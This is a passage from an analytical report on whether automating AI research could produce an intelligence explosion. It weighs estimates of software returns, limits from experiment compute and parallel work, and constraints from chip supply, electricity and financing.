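Better software may instead make each automated researcher more capable. Chan and colleagues treat this case the same way, assuming that the effective number of researchers rises in proportion to the gain in software, though they call this assumption "potentially questionable".

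### Nine doublings

The equation also implies that each doubling of software quality takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before it. In all three cases below, the first doubling takes 4.5 months, and nine doublings make the software 512 times better.

| λ | β | r | Each doubling compared with the one before | Ninth doubling | All nine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.40 | 1.01 | 1.39 | 24% shorter | 16 days | About 17 months |
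| Equal to β | Equal to λ | 1 | Same length | 4.5 months | About 40 months |
| 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 23% longer | 24 months | About 107 months |

The 17 months in the first row come from Chan and colleagues, who averaged published estimates of λ and β for three subfields of AI. By the end, progress is more than ten times as fast as at the start, so what now takes a year takes about five weeks. The totals in the second and third rows were calculated for this report with the same formula, using values chosen to show the other two regimes.

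The 4.5 months is an estimate of how long better software currently takes to double training efficiency, and every total in the table scales with it. Efficiency has doubled more slowly, about every nine months, by the measure based on matching GPT-2. The three cases would take about 35, 81 and 214 months if they started from that pace.

A λ of 1.40 is also suspiciously high, because it means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles progress, although Chan and colleagues list duplicated effort among the obstacles to an explosion. Tadepalli assumes that λ is at most 1, as does the philosopher Toby Ord in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Lowering λ to 1 while keeping β at 1.01 would reduce r to 0.99, and growth would slowly fade. Lowering β in proportion to λ would keep r at 1.39, and the nine doublings would take about 21 months. The second correction is fairer,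 because we can estimate the ratio between the exponents more directly from growth data than either exponent alone.

The table assumes that research starts at today's pace, but full automation would probably bring a sudden jump in labour. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's chips can generate about 10 trillion tokens (the pieces of text that a language model produces) a day. In one set of research tests, models used about 500,000 tokens on work that would take a person a day. At that rate, the chips could run 20 million automated researchers, give or take a factor of ten. The leading companies employ thousands of people. This assumes that expert-level AI would need no more computing power to run than today's systems.

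Such a jump would speed up research whatever the value of r. If it made research ten times as fast, nine doublings would take 11 months instead of 107 with the exponents in the bottom row. Progress would stay above its old pace for about a year and a half, and by then the software would be about 2,000 times better. A fizzle could therefore follow a very large burst of progress, although a shortage of chips for experiments might make the initial jump much smaller.

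### How large is r?

If software quality and research effort both grow at steady rates, r is the growth rate of software quality divided by the growth rate of research effort. For example, if research effort doubles every year and software quality quadruples, r is 2. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* describes this ratio as the conventional way to judge whether the loop would explode.

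Evidence from other industries mostly concerns β. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, studied fields including computer hardware and agriculture. Chan and colleagues summarise it as finding that much more research labour is needed to sustain the same rate of progress. That means β is above zero, but r could still be well above 1. Davidson's figure for hardware, for instance, was about five doublings of chip performance per dollar for each doubling of total research spending. The return to labour alone would be lower, because spending also pays for equipment.

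Tadepalli collects several estimates of r for software. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) estimated it from the history of computer chess, and Davidson and Houlden (2025) from computer vision. Eth and Davidson (2025) compared doubling times in several domains with the growth of research inputs. Ho and Whitfill (2025) estimated r for three subfields, including vision and language models, and Chan and colleagues took their exponents from this work.

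| Estimate | Area | Central value | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Eth and Davidson | Several domains | None given | 1–4 |
| Tadepalli | Efficiency of AI models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

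Ho and Whitfill's central values all lie between 1.2 and 1.9. Their 90% interval for the third subfield runs from 0.38 to 2.71, so only the interval for language models excludes values below 1, and it does so narrowly. The estimates are also not fully independent, because Ho worked on two of these studies, Davidson worked on another two, and two of the estimates use computer vision.

Tadepalli's own estimate mainly concerns inference, the running of finished models, because inference efficiency determines how many automated researchers a stock of chips can support. In his main source, the computing needed to reach a fixed score on graduate-level science questions fell by a factor of about 3.2 a year. Because this figure rests on a few open models over a short period, he pools it with three estimates of training efficiency and concludes that efficiency grew about 2.5-fold a year. Staff at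 leading laboratories grew about 2.4-fold a year, so his estimate of r is barely above 1.

He then ran 200,000 simulations with inputs drawn from the published ranges. For an explosion to occur, his model also requires AI to take over people's remaining tasks quickly enough, and both conditions held in 49% of the draws. He warns that this share is not a probability, since he chose the distributions to cover the range of the evidence. The rate of efficiency progress accounts for 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, more than all his other inputs together. None of the draws in the slowest fifth for efficiency progress led to an explosion, compared with 85% in the fastest fifth.

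### Were the gains due to software?

All these estimates come from a period when developers were also using far more computing power every year. A software-driven explosion would have to happen with a roughly fixed stock of chips, so the estimates may be a poor guide to it.

Researchers usually measure software progress as the improvement left after accounting for extra training compute. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example of how this can mislead, in which ability equals training compute multiplied by the smaller of software quality and training compute. If software quality and compute both rise from 10 to 100, ability rises a hundredfold, from 100 to 10,000, and the usual method attributes tenfold to compute and tenfold to software. But if compute had stayed at 10, the same improvement in software would have added nothing.

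Real algorithms are less extreme, but some work much better in large training runs. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates by Gundlach and others that efficiency in the first stage of training improved 1.5-fold a year at small scale and 2.5-fold at the largest scale. Dividing these rates by the growth in laboratory staff gives an r of about 0.5 at small scale and 1.1 at large scale. They also list an estimate of a tenfold yearly gain across all stages of training, which would make r about 2.7. The choice of efficiency measure can therefore determine whether the model predicts a fizzle or an explosion.

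The dependence on scale may have arisen partly because researchers expected more chips every year and so had little reason to look for methods suited to a fixed number. If the supply stopped growing, they might look for such methods and find more of them than the historical record suggests.

Extra chips also helped researchers run more experiments, so an estimate that compares progress only with the number of researchers overstates their contribution. Cunningham and colleagues count both inputs. They assume that efficiency, staff and experimental compute each grew about threefold a year, which gives a return of about 1 on staff and chips together. The return on labour with chips held fixed would be lower.

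Other omissions make r look too low. Most estimates cover only the first stage of training, leaving out later training and the tools that help a model act. They also treat a more capable researcher as equivalent to several ordinary ones. If no number of mediocre researchers can replace an exceptional one, the equation may understate how much improvements in ability add to research.

The way researchers measure labour could bias estimates of r in either direction. Ho and Whitfill counted the people who had published papers in each field, which leaves out people in neighbouring fields whose work also helped. This biases the estimate only if the number of people left out grew at a different rate from the number counted.

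It is also unclear what A should measure. Computer scientists usually rate chess programs on the Elo scale, which Ord points out is a logarithm of playing strength. A program can therefore improve steadily in Elo points while its odds of beating a fixed opponent grow exponentially. Measuring A as computational efficiency avoids this problem, but the model then describes a growing supply of labour of the same quality. Ord regards this version of the model as something of a lower bound, since AI could also work on making itself more intelligent.

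The evidence does not show whether r is above or below 1. Of all these biases, the growth of compute is the most serious for a software-driven explosion, because the historical estimates come from a period of growing compute, and such an explosion would have to happen without that growth. An estimate of 1.2 from the past decade is therefore compatible with an r below 1 on a fixed stock of chips.

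### Why acceleration cannot last

Even if r starts above 1, it must eventually fall below 1, because there are physical limits to how much useful work a chip can do. The equation leaves out these limits because it treats λ and β as constants. In the first row of the table, all the doublings after the ninth would take less than two months in total, and software quality would reach infinity about 19 months after the start, so the equation must stop being accurate before then.

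The loop could weaken much earlier if AI can improve only part of the process. Suppose training a model involves two steps that use equal amounts of computing, and AI can improve only one. Cutting that step's computing by a factor of a thousand reduces the total by just under half, and further gains add almost nothing. Cunningham and colleagues call the resulting acceleration a "growth spurt". They expect AI to help most where people can check results easily, such as in making models run faster, and less in designing new architectures. Some parts also have little room for improvement. For example, code that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast.

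Although r must eventually fall below 1, how much progress happens first matters more. If r falls below 1 after only two more doublings, AI at that point might look much like today's. After twenty doublings, software would be a million times better, and the slowdown would come too late to make the takeoff slow.

### How long does each round take?

The growth equation treats feedback as continuous, with every small improvement immediately speeding up the next. In practice, developers have to find an improvement, build it into a system and put that system to work. Ord calls the length of this cycle the generation time and shows that it changes how an explosion unfolds.

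He separates two kinds of growth that the usual equation merges: super-exponential growth, in which the percentage growth rate rises, and singular growth, which also reaches infinity at a definite date. Whenever r is above 1, the continuous equation produces both. If progress instead comes in rounds of fixed length, singular growth is impossible, because only a finite number of rounds fit before any date and each adds a finite amount.

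Suppose A starts at 1 and gains A² per month. If the feedback is continuous, A reaches infinity after exactly one month. If each round takes a month, A goes from 1 to 2, then 6, 42 and 1,806. A still grows extremely fast, but it stays finite after any number of rounds.

Growth can reach infinity in a finite time only if the rounds of improvement shrink towards zero quickly enough for infinitely many of them to fit into that time. Ord takes an example from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, who imagined digital researchers that double the speed of the computers they run on. The first doubling takes two years, the second one year and the third six months, so infinitely many doublings fit into four years. Each round then needs to add very little. Ord considers it highly unlikely that the length of real rounds could approach zero. AI can revise the software around a model within seconds,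 but better training methods take months and a new generation of chip-making machines can take decades.

Ord finds it plausible that an explosion would happen in stages if generation time has a minimum. Human research first produces ordinary exponential growth. As AI takes over the research, each generation takes less time and the growth rate climbs. Once generation time reaches its minimum, growth becomes exponential again at a much higher rate, then levels off as AI nears some limit. For example, if each generation improves software by 50%, software gets about twice as good in a year when generations take six months, and about 130 times as good when they take one month.

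Measurements from the middle stage are hard to interpret because a rising growth rate may only mean that the rounds are still getting shorter. Ord gives the example of an ability measure that grows by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after. If that pattern continues, the measure never reaches infinity on a fixed date, though an observer might conclude that it will. He argues that no measurement over a limited period can confirm or rule out singular growth without strong assumptions about later growth. An r above 1 is some evidence of an explosion, but he also wants developers to report their generation times.

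A takeoff could still be fast and dangerous. Ord notes that if AI made research ten times as fast, with no further acceleration, society would face a decade's worth of progress every year.

### Loops through chips and the economy

AI can also increase the resources available for its own development by helping to design better chips, build more of them and earn the money to pay for them. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models an economy in which research in one sector makes research in others more productive, and higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if these two feedback loops together outweigh the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas.

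In a similar condition from Cunningham and colleagues, progress accelerates if three terms add up to more than 1. The first is the strength of the software loop, which equals r when AI does all the research and E is proportional to A. The second covers extra output that pays for training compute and data, and the third covers output that pays for research chips. If the first term is 0.7 and the other two are 0.2 each, the software loop alone would fade, but the total of 1.1 is enough for acceleration.

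The same reasoning applies to a single company that uses revenue from better models to buy more chips. Cunningham and colleagues think this loop is already visible, but they note that AI laboratories still get most of their money from investors. The strength of the loop would therefore depend partly on investors' expectations.

*Once AI research is automated will AI progress accelerate*, by the research organisation Forethought, puts the chance that each feedback loop could sustain acceleration by itself at about 50% for software, 65% for chip technology and 80% for chip production. These figures are judgements based on qualitative arguments. The economists Trammell and Korinek similarly find that fully automating production, so that machines can make more machines, would dramatically raise economic growth by itself, but that automating research and development alone might not.

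The loops that seem most likely to sustain acceleration are also the slowest, because better chips usually require years of manufacturing and construction. If the software loop fizzled, progress could slow for several years and then accelerate again as new factories opened. In a simple simulation by Davidson and colleagues, full automation of software research and 5% automation in other sectors leads to a singularity within six years. Ord's objection applies strongly to results like this, because the hardware loops depend on factories and machines that cannot be replaced ever more quickly.

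## Could automated research be held back by experiments, delays or tasks left to people?

The growth equation behind r includes only research labour. Automated researchers also need chips to test their ideas, and a better model can help with research only after months of training. People may still have to do part of the work. Any of these could slow progress even if a laboratory could run millions of automated researchers.

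### Experiments on a fixed stock of chips

AI researchers test their ideas by training models and comparing the results. A software-driven explosion would multiply the thinking while the chips for these experiments stayed the same. How much research that adds depends on the elasticity of substitution between labour and experiment compute, written σ (sigma). Economists often describe the relationship with the constant-elasticity production function:

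research effort = [γK^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ)L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

K is experiment compute, L is research labour, and γ (gamma) is the weight on compute. If σ is 1, the formula becomes K^γ × L^(1−γ).

Suppose K and L both start at 1 with equal weights, and labour (L) then rises to 100. If σ is 0.5, the inner and outer exponents are both −1, so research effort is 1 divided by the average of 1 and 1/100, or about 2. If σ is 1, research effort is the square root of 100, which is 10. If σ is 2, it is the square of the average of 1 and 10, or about 30.

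| σ | 100 times the labour, equal weights | 100 times the labour, labour weight of one third | Unlimited labour, equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 7.5 | 3.6 | 512 |
| 1 | 10 | 4.6 | No limit |
| 2 | 30 | 16 | No limit |

Equal weights may give labour too much weight. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that salaries make up about a third of the cost of developing a model. If firms choose their inputs well, an input's share of spending equals its weight at the starting point, so labour's weight there would be about a third.

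Any σ below 1 limits research effort, but the limit can be very high. At σ = 0.9, unlimited labour would multiply research effort by 512, enough for a huge burst of progress before it faded.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, work out how the condition for an explosion depends on σ. If σ is above 1, r has to exceed 1, as usual. If σ is exactly 1, r multiplied by labour's weight has to exceed 1, so with equal weights r must be above 2. If σ is below 1, an explosion requires ideas to get easier to find as software improves. But if ideas did get easier to find, a fixed team of people could set off an explosion without any AI, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

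### Two answers from the same four firms

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from the choices that OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek made between 2014 and 2024. When wages rise relative to the price of compute, firms buy more compute per employee, and the increase is larger if they can easily substitute compute for labour. Whitfill and Wu measured σ as the percentage rise in compute per employee when the ratio of wages to compute prices rises by 1%. From 27 observations, each covering one firm in one year, they estimated σ at 2.58, which makes compute and labour strong substitutes.

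They then tried a version in which experiments have to grow with the models they are meant to improve. This version replaces raw compute with the number of near-frontier experiments a firm can run, which is its research compute divided by the compute in its training runs. The estimated elasticity fell to −0.10. The model doesn't allow a negative elasticity, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If the elasticity is zero, extra researchers add nothing unless the firm also runs more experiments.

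Prices explain the reversal. Computing got much cheaper relative to wages, and firms spent a growing share of their money on it, as one would expect if it can replace labour. But frontier training runs grew so fast that the price of one near-frontier experiment rose faster than wages. If firms spend a growing share on something that is getting more expensive relative to wages, they probably can't replace it with labour.

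Whitfill and Wu leave the question open because each version has a serious weakness. The baseline has better data, but adding training compute to the regression completely changed its estimate, which should not have happened if the baseline were correct. The frontier-experiments version depends on research compute, which firms do not publish. Whitfill and Wu assumed that every firm spent a third as much on it as on training in every year, because The Information had reported that ratio for OpenAI in 2024. This assumption makes the number of near-frontier experiments constant, so only differences in headcount determine the result, although the model is supposed to estimate how firms trade those experiments against labour.

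Cunningham and colleagues cite a very different split for OpenAI in 2024, with about 90% of research and development compute going to experiments and 10% to final training runs. Using the wrong ratio could bias both estimates if the true ratio changed over the years, but not if it stayed the same.

The baseline estimate is also sensitive to how compute prices are calculated. Adjusting that calculation lowers it from 2.58 to 0.89, although Whitfill and Wu describe their results as qualitatively similar in every check they ran. The lower estimate has a standard error of 0.10, so the true value could be on either side of 1, the threshold that matters most. Better evidence would have to come from inside the laboratories. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute. A cheaper option would be to ask managers how much faster they would progress with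 twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

### Getting more out of each experiment

Researchers can often learn about large models by training small ones. Chan and colleagues note that some extrapolations from very small training runs already work and that further research might improve them, though small experiments may reveal little about what works at ever larger scales.

In Whitfill and Wu's model, a firm that can extrapolate from runs a thousandth of the frontier's size can run a thousand times as many useful experiments. That would speed up research, but a fixed multiplier doesn't change the conditions for an intelligence explosion. AI would have to keep getting better at extrapolating to sustain one. Better training algorithms don't remove the bottleneck in the version of the model where experiments must be run at frontier scale, because they increase the effective compute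 for experiments and for frontier runs in the same proportion.

AI could also choose its experiments better. *TasteVal* (2026) compares AI systems with human experts on experimental taste, the judgement that gets more progress from each unit of experiment compute. It estimates that taste doubles with every 4.6 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, compared with about 8 points in a takeoff model from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. With the faster rate, improving taste is enough for self-sustaining acceleration in 88% of the model's simulations, up from 51%. The 88% is less certain than the measurement behind it because it also depends on an assumption about parts of research taste that *TasteVal* did not measure. Still, judgement that keeps improving would ease a shortage of experiments, while adding more researchers of the same ability might not.

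Running automated researchers also uses chips that could have run experiments. Cunningham and colleagues quote OpenAI as saying in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run models for internal coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. The share must have started at 1% or less, so the early increases could take chips from experiments without slowing them much. It cannot grow a hundredfold again, and further increases would cut into experiments more.

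### Training runs that take months

A training run can take three months or more, according to Chan and colleagues. Until it ends, the previous model has to do the research, so long runs add to the generation time that Ord describes. Even at four generations a year, progress would be very fast if each generation made as much progress as now takes a year.

Developers can shorten the wait by repeatedly improving the same model after its main training and by using efficiency gains to train for less time. With a fixed stock of chips, a run's effective compute is proportional to efficiency multiplied by the length of the run. If efficiency has quadrupled, a developer can match the old three-month model in about three weeks, train a model with twice its effective compute in six weeks, or train one with four times as much in three months. Shorter runs therefore mean a smaller step in ability each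 time. Chan and colleagues found no direct evidence on how much such delays would hold research back, and they consider it unclear how much the workarounds can help.

### How many researchers can work at once?

The growth equation lets progress become arbitrarily fast if enough researchers work at the same time. The penalty for parallel research, λ, reduces the percentage by which each doubling of the workforce speeds up progress, but that percentage stays the same however large the workforce gets. The economist Phil Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, finds this implausible. He points out that no number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find improvements, build them and test them, probably over several rounds.

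Trammell proposes that research also needs "parallelization technology", the tools and methods for dividing up work and combining the results. At any moment, the available tools limit how many researchers can contribute usefully, and raising that limit takes its own research. He thinks a shortage of researchers has usually been the tighter constraint, but that could change once AI allows their number to grow extremely quickly.

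The outcome after automation then depends on how fast the limit rises. If the limit keeps up with the growth in research inputs, the usual analysis holds. If it rises more slowly than those inputs but faster than the technology the researchers are improving, an explosion still happens but takes longer. If it rises only fast enough to sustain exponential growth, automation may speed up progress without making it accelerate indefinitely. In this model, an r above 1 is still necessary for an explosion but no longer sufficient.

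Experiments are part of the limit on automated research because many of their computations have to wait for earlier ones. More chips allow more experiments to run at once, but only technological advances such as faster chips shorten each experiment. In *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis*, Liu, Preechakul and colleagues (2025) use complexity theory to argue that some problems, including mathematical reasoning and physical simulation, require a chain of dependent steps that can't efficiently run in parallel. Their argument is about computation in machine learning, so it doesn't measure how much of AI research consists of such problems.

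Researchers also have to learn from each other's results and avoid repeating each other's work. AI may be much better at this than people, since new copies can start with everything their predecessors knew, without years of training, and can share code and experiment logs. Trammell expects a large one-time gain from switching from human researchers to AI. But copies of one model share its biases. Trammell suggests that Einstein and Bohr together may have advanced quantum mechanics faster than a hundred copies of Einstein would have. He thinks developers could eventually make teams of AIs more varied than teams of people.

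Measurements of large teams are scarce. In a 2026 essay for the blog Noahpinion, the futurist Ramez Naam argues that extra agents solve many problems faster but add little ability to solve harder ones. He reads the best available evidence as showing logarithmic gains or worse, so that going from 100 agents to 1,000 adds no more than going from 10 to 100 did. That would be too weak to sustain the software loop. Each doubling of efficiency would double the number of agents, which would add a fixed amount of research. But the research needed for each doubling would rise by a fixed percentage, so it would eventually grow faster than the research the agents supply. By contrast, the λ of 1.40 that Chan and colleagues use would make software improve about 2.6 times as fast with each doubling of research labour.

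Naam also reports that OpenAI came to use 124 times as many tokens per researcher while running only 1.6 times as many experiments per researcher. If the number of experiments grows as a power of the number of tokens, those figures imply an exponent of about 0.1, so doubling the experiments would take roughly a thousand times as many tokens. But the number of experiments may have grown slowly because OpenAI had too few chips to run them. In that case, the figures are weak evidence about parallel agents and better evidence of an experiment bottleneck. They also don't measure whether the experiments got better.

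Naam's evidence is strongest for single hard problems, but much of AI research consists of separate small improvements. He accepts that the output of agents working on independent jobs can grow in proportion to their number. The curves may also change as developers train models to cooperate. In Understanding AI's *Why agent swarms could be the next “scaling law”*, OpenAI researcher Noam Brown says the company now trains some models alongside other agents and gives them tools to message each other. Earlier attempts at cooperation had not worked very well, and Brown thought they needed too much handholding.

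In September 2026 OpenAI announced that about 10,000 agents, working at once for 88 hours, had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the best-known open problems in mathematics. Naam objects that the size of the team does not show how much the additional agents contributed, since a thousand might have done almost as well or might have failed. Trammell suggests a more direct test, in which researchers give larger and larger teams of agents the same well-defined task, such as making a small language model cheaper to train, and the same amount of time. They could then see at what team size agents start to duplicate work, and how much that size increases with better coordination tools.

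### Tasks left to people

If people still have to do some research tasks, those tasks can limit research as a whole, just as a shortage of experiments can. Tadepalli's model separates two kinds of progress that affect this limit. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency is how much work it does on those tasks with a given amount of compute.

Capability sets a ceiling on research, as in Davidson's automation formula, which in terms of σ is 1 divided by the human share of tasks, raised to the power 1/(1−σ). Here σ measures how well one research task can make up for another, a different quantity from the one Whitfill and Wu estimated. Tadepalli takes 0.61 from Epoch AI's GATE model, which implies these ceilings:

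| Share of research tasks AI can do | Most that research effort can rise |
|---|---|
| 50% | 6-fold |
| 80% | 62-fold |
| 90% | About 370-fold |

Efficiency determines how close research gets to the ceiling. If AI can do 90% of the tasks but the available chips supply only ten times as much labour as the human staff, total labour is 11 times what it was, so research effort can rise at most 11-fold. Greater capability would spread the same chips over more tasks, while greater efficiency would have the same effect as adding researchers. An explosion therefore requires both capability and efficiency to improve quickly.

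To estimate how quickly capability improves, Tadepalli measures a task's difficulty by how long it would take a skilled person. He assumes that AI can do every task shorter than its time horizon and none longer. Using 96 timed tasks from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, he finds that each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60% of the work still left to people. The horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023, and he attributes 46% of its growth to better software. This gives a return of 3.45 for capability, compared with 1.07 for efficiency, and both must exceed 1 for an explosion. The 95% interval for capability runs from 0.60 to 8.22, so its return could be below 1, but efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80% of his simulations.

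The high estimate for the return on capability depends heavily on measuring a task's difficulty by how long it takes a person. Deciding which research direction to pursue might take an expert ten minutes and still be harder to automate than a week of programming. Anthropic figures reported by Chan and colleagues suggest that automation is slower. In March 2026, AI did 1% of the company's research and development work with people supervising only at a high level, and by August it did 26%. The remaining share of the work shrank by about a quarter in five months, whereas Tadepalli's estimates imply a fall of about two thirds. Putting the slower rate into his formula gives a return on capability of about 1, which would make human tasks as serious a constraint as efficiency.

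That comparison is rough because it covers one company over a few months, and a laboratory may still give people work that AI could already do. Tadepalli also acknowledges two omissions with opposite effects. His model leaves out experiment compute, and the need for it could make an explosion harder. The model also counts superhuman research judgement only as an efficiency gain, so it leaves out an explosion driven by that judgement.

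### How a bottleneck can look like an explosion

A bottleneck may start to limit progress only after a period of real acceleration, as in the growth spurts that Cunningham and colleagues describe. The earlier example of a two-step training process can illustrate this if the step that AI can improve uses 90% of the computing at the start. That step's efficiency first doubles in 4.5 months, and each further doubling takes 24% less time than the one before. The other step does not improve.

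| Doubling | Time taken | Improvement in AI's step | Overall improvement | Overall growth per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4.5 months | 2× | 1.8× | 14% |
| Second | 3.4 months | 4× | 3.1× | 17% |
| Third | 2.6 months | 8× | 4.7× | 18% |
| Fourth | 2.0 months | 16× | 6.4× | 17% |
| Fifth | 1.5 months | 32× | 7.8× | 14% |
| Sixth | 1.1 months | 64× | 8.8× | 11% |

Overall growth rises for about ten months and then falls, even though AI keeps improving its own step ever faster. By the end of the fifth doubling, that step uses only 22% of the remaining computing, so improving it further has little effect, and the total can never improve more than tenfold. A real spurt would probably fade sooner, because the AI doing the research would also improve more slowly as overall progress slowed.

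The spurt can resume if AI learns to improve the other step too. Agents might also use up the improvements they can find in each step, then make little progress until a better model arrives. Cunningham and colleagues want researchers to document which kinds of algorithm AI is helping to improve most. Without that information, an observer ten months into this example would see three rounds of rising growth and could not tell whether a slowdown was coming.

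## Could the growth of compute, money, power or data slow down?

Shortages inside a laboratory would become more serious if the outside supply of chips and data stopped growing quickly. Epoch AI estimates that the compute used in frontier training runs has grown by a factor of four to five each year since 2010, and by a factor of about five each year for language models since 2020.

Chip supply has not kept up with that. Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, a running list of its findings, reports that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024, down from about six in 2023, when companies rushed to buy Nvidia's H100 chip. Epoch AI also sees signs of a further slowdown since 2024, but they are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

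Developers have made up the difference by training for longer and by giving their largest runs a bigger share of the world's chips. If runs stopped getting longer, fivefold annual growth would require that share to double every year. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used 20–30% of the world's AI compute in 2025, so they could double their share about twice before reaching 100%. They can also move chips from experiments to final training runs. In September 2025, Epoch AI thought moving chips this way could keep training compute growing fivefold annually for another year or two.

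*Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article in Transformer, reports that developers stopped enlarging the first stage of training for a while because they had run out of chips and had found more efficient ways to turn compute into ability. It treats this as a pause while companies built more data centres.

### The length of training runs

Epoch AI found in July 2025 that the training time of frontier language models had grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020. It attributes about a third of all scaling since 2018 to longer training runs, although 1.4-fold growth is closer to a fifth of a fivefold total on a logarithmic scale.

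Very long training runs are wasteful because chips and algorithms improve in the meantime, so a developer who starts later can use better ones and may overtake an earlier rival. Epoch AI's *The Longest Training Run* derives the best length for a run. If chips and algorithms together improve at a rate g, and a run has to use whatever was available when it began, the work it completes by a fixed date is proportional to L × e^(−gL), where L is its length. This is largest when L = 1/g. With algorithms improving threefold a year and chips giving 1.35 times as much computing per dollar each year, g is about 1.4, so the best length is 8.6 months. On the current trend, frontier runs reach that length around May 2027, with a 90% interval from August 2025 to September 2029.

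Faster software progress would lower the limit on how long a training run should last. If algorithms improved tenfold a year, the best length would be less than five months, so each run on a fixed stock of chips would use less compute.

The formula is only a rough guide to what developers do. A forum post, *Empirical Evidence Against “The Longest Training Run”*, finds that past runs fit all but the shortest of the limits Epoch AI calculated, but that the data do not support Epoch's account of how researchers behave. Developers can also make up for shorter runs by using more chips. If they didn't, training compute would grow about 3.6 times a year instead of about 5.

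### Chips, memory and electricity

AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor quickly enough to keep it busy. The Federal Reserve (2026) says this memory is becoming a binding constraint. Two Korean companies, Samsung and SK Hynix, make most of it and about 70% of the world's ordinary working memory.

In 2024, Epoch AI projected that there would be enough chips by 2030 for a training run of about 9 × 10²⁹ FLOP, with estimates ranging from 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰. That is about 1,800 times the compute used to train xAI's Grok 4, the largest run Epoch AI lists, at roughly 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If training compute grew fivefold a year, it would reach the projected level in a little under five years. But if chip supply grew 2.5-fold a year, it would increase only about seventyfold in that time, and the remaining factor of 25 would have to come from longer runs and developers using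 a larger share of the chips.

Building more capacity takes longer as the sums get larger. Epoch AI's September 2025 essay estimates the delay between planning an investment and using what it pays for:

| What the developer has to do | Investment in compute | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Rent chips | Under $30 million | Almost none |
| Buy chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About 6 months |
| Build a data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
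| Build a very large data centre or a power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Upgrade a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Build an advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

The essay's best guess is that each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year of delay. Investors are unlikely to pay for a thousandfold increase all at once, so they fund one step and wait to see what it earns. The longer construction takes, the longer they wait. OpenAI had over $15 billion worth of compute in 2025, growing 2.2-fold a year. On that trend it would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, but the longer delays would postpone the cluster to around 2035.

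These delays can shrink. xAI built its Colossus data centre in 122 days, and according to the essay, each tenfold increase could add as little as four months of delay. Spending has also grown faster since the essay appeared. In November 2026, Epoch AI estimated that compute spending was growing about threefold a year at OpenAI and fourfold at Anthropic. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Earlier forecasts of a slowdown were also premature. CSET, a Georgetown University think tank, once expected AI developers to shift partly away from using ever more compute.

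Electricity use is growing more slowly than compute because newer chips do more work per watt. The largest AI data centre's computing capacity has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI, while Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that its power capacity doubles every ten months. This implies that computing per watt rises about 1.4-fold a year. At that rate, if the world's AI computing capacity keeps growing 2.5-fold a year, AI's demand for power would grow about 1.75-fold a year.

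The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* reported in January 2026 that the world's AI chips needed over 10 gigawatts, about twice what New York City uses. Growth of 1.75-fold a year would bring that to roughly 95 gigawatts by the start of 2030. A McKinsey projection cited by The Information puts data-centre demand at 156 gigawatts by 2030. If suppliers can meet that demand, power need not end the trend before then. Large American power plants have usually taken two to six years to build, so there is little time to delay decisions on new ones. War could also slow construction. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work* from April 2026, a long crisis in the Strait of Hormuz probably would not derail the expansion, but could slow it and disrupt investment from the Gulf states.

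### Money and investors' confidence

Spending on computing infrastructure reached 1.4% of US GDP in the first quarter of 2026, up from 0.7% before the AI boom. Global capital spending on AI is approaching $1 trillion a year. Epoch AI notes that, at that scale, producing compute much faster would require dramatic economic changes.

Even the present rate of growth is hard to sustain. If the amount of computing capacity sold grows 2.5-fold a year and a dollar buys 1.35 times as much each year, spending has to grow about 1.85-fold a year. At that rate, spending that starts just under 1% of world output would pass 10% in about four years. All investment combined is only about a quarter of world output. Spending growth therefore has to slow by around 2030, unless AI makes the world economy grow much faster.

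The money may run short sooner. In June 2026, Epoch AI calculated that capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on course to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter. They would then have to draw on savings, borrow or sell shares. The Information calls capital the main bottleneck, with a gigawatt of capacity costing up to $50 billion. But Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) takes Anthropic's expansion as a sign that financing is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle.

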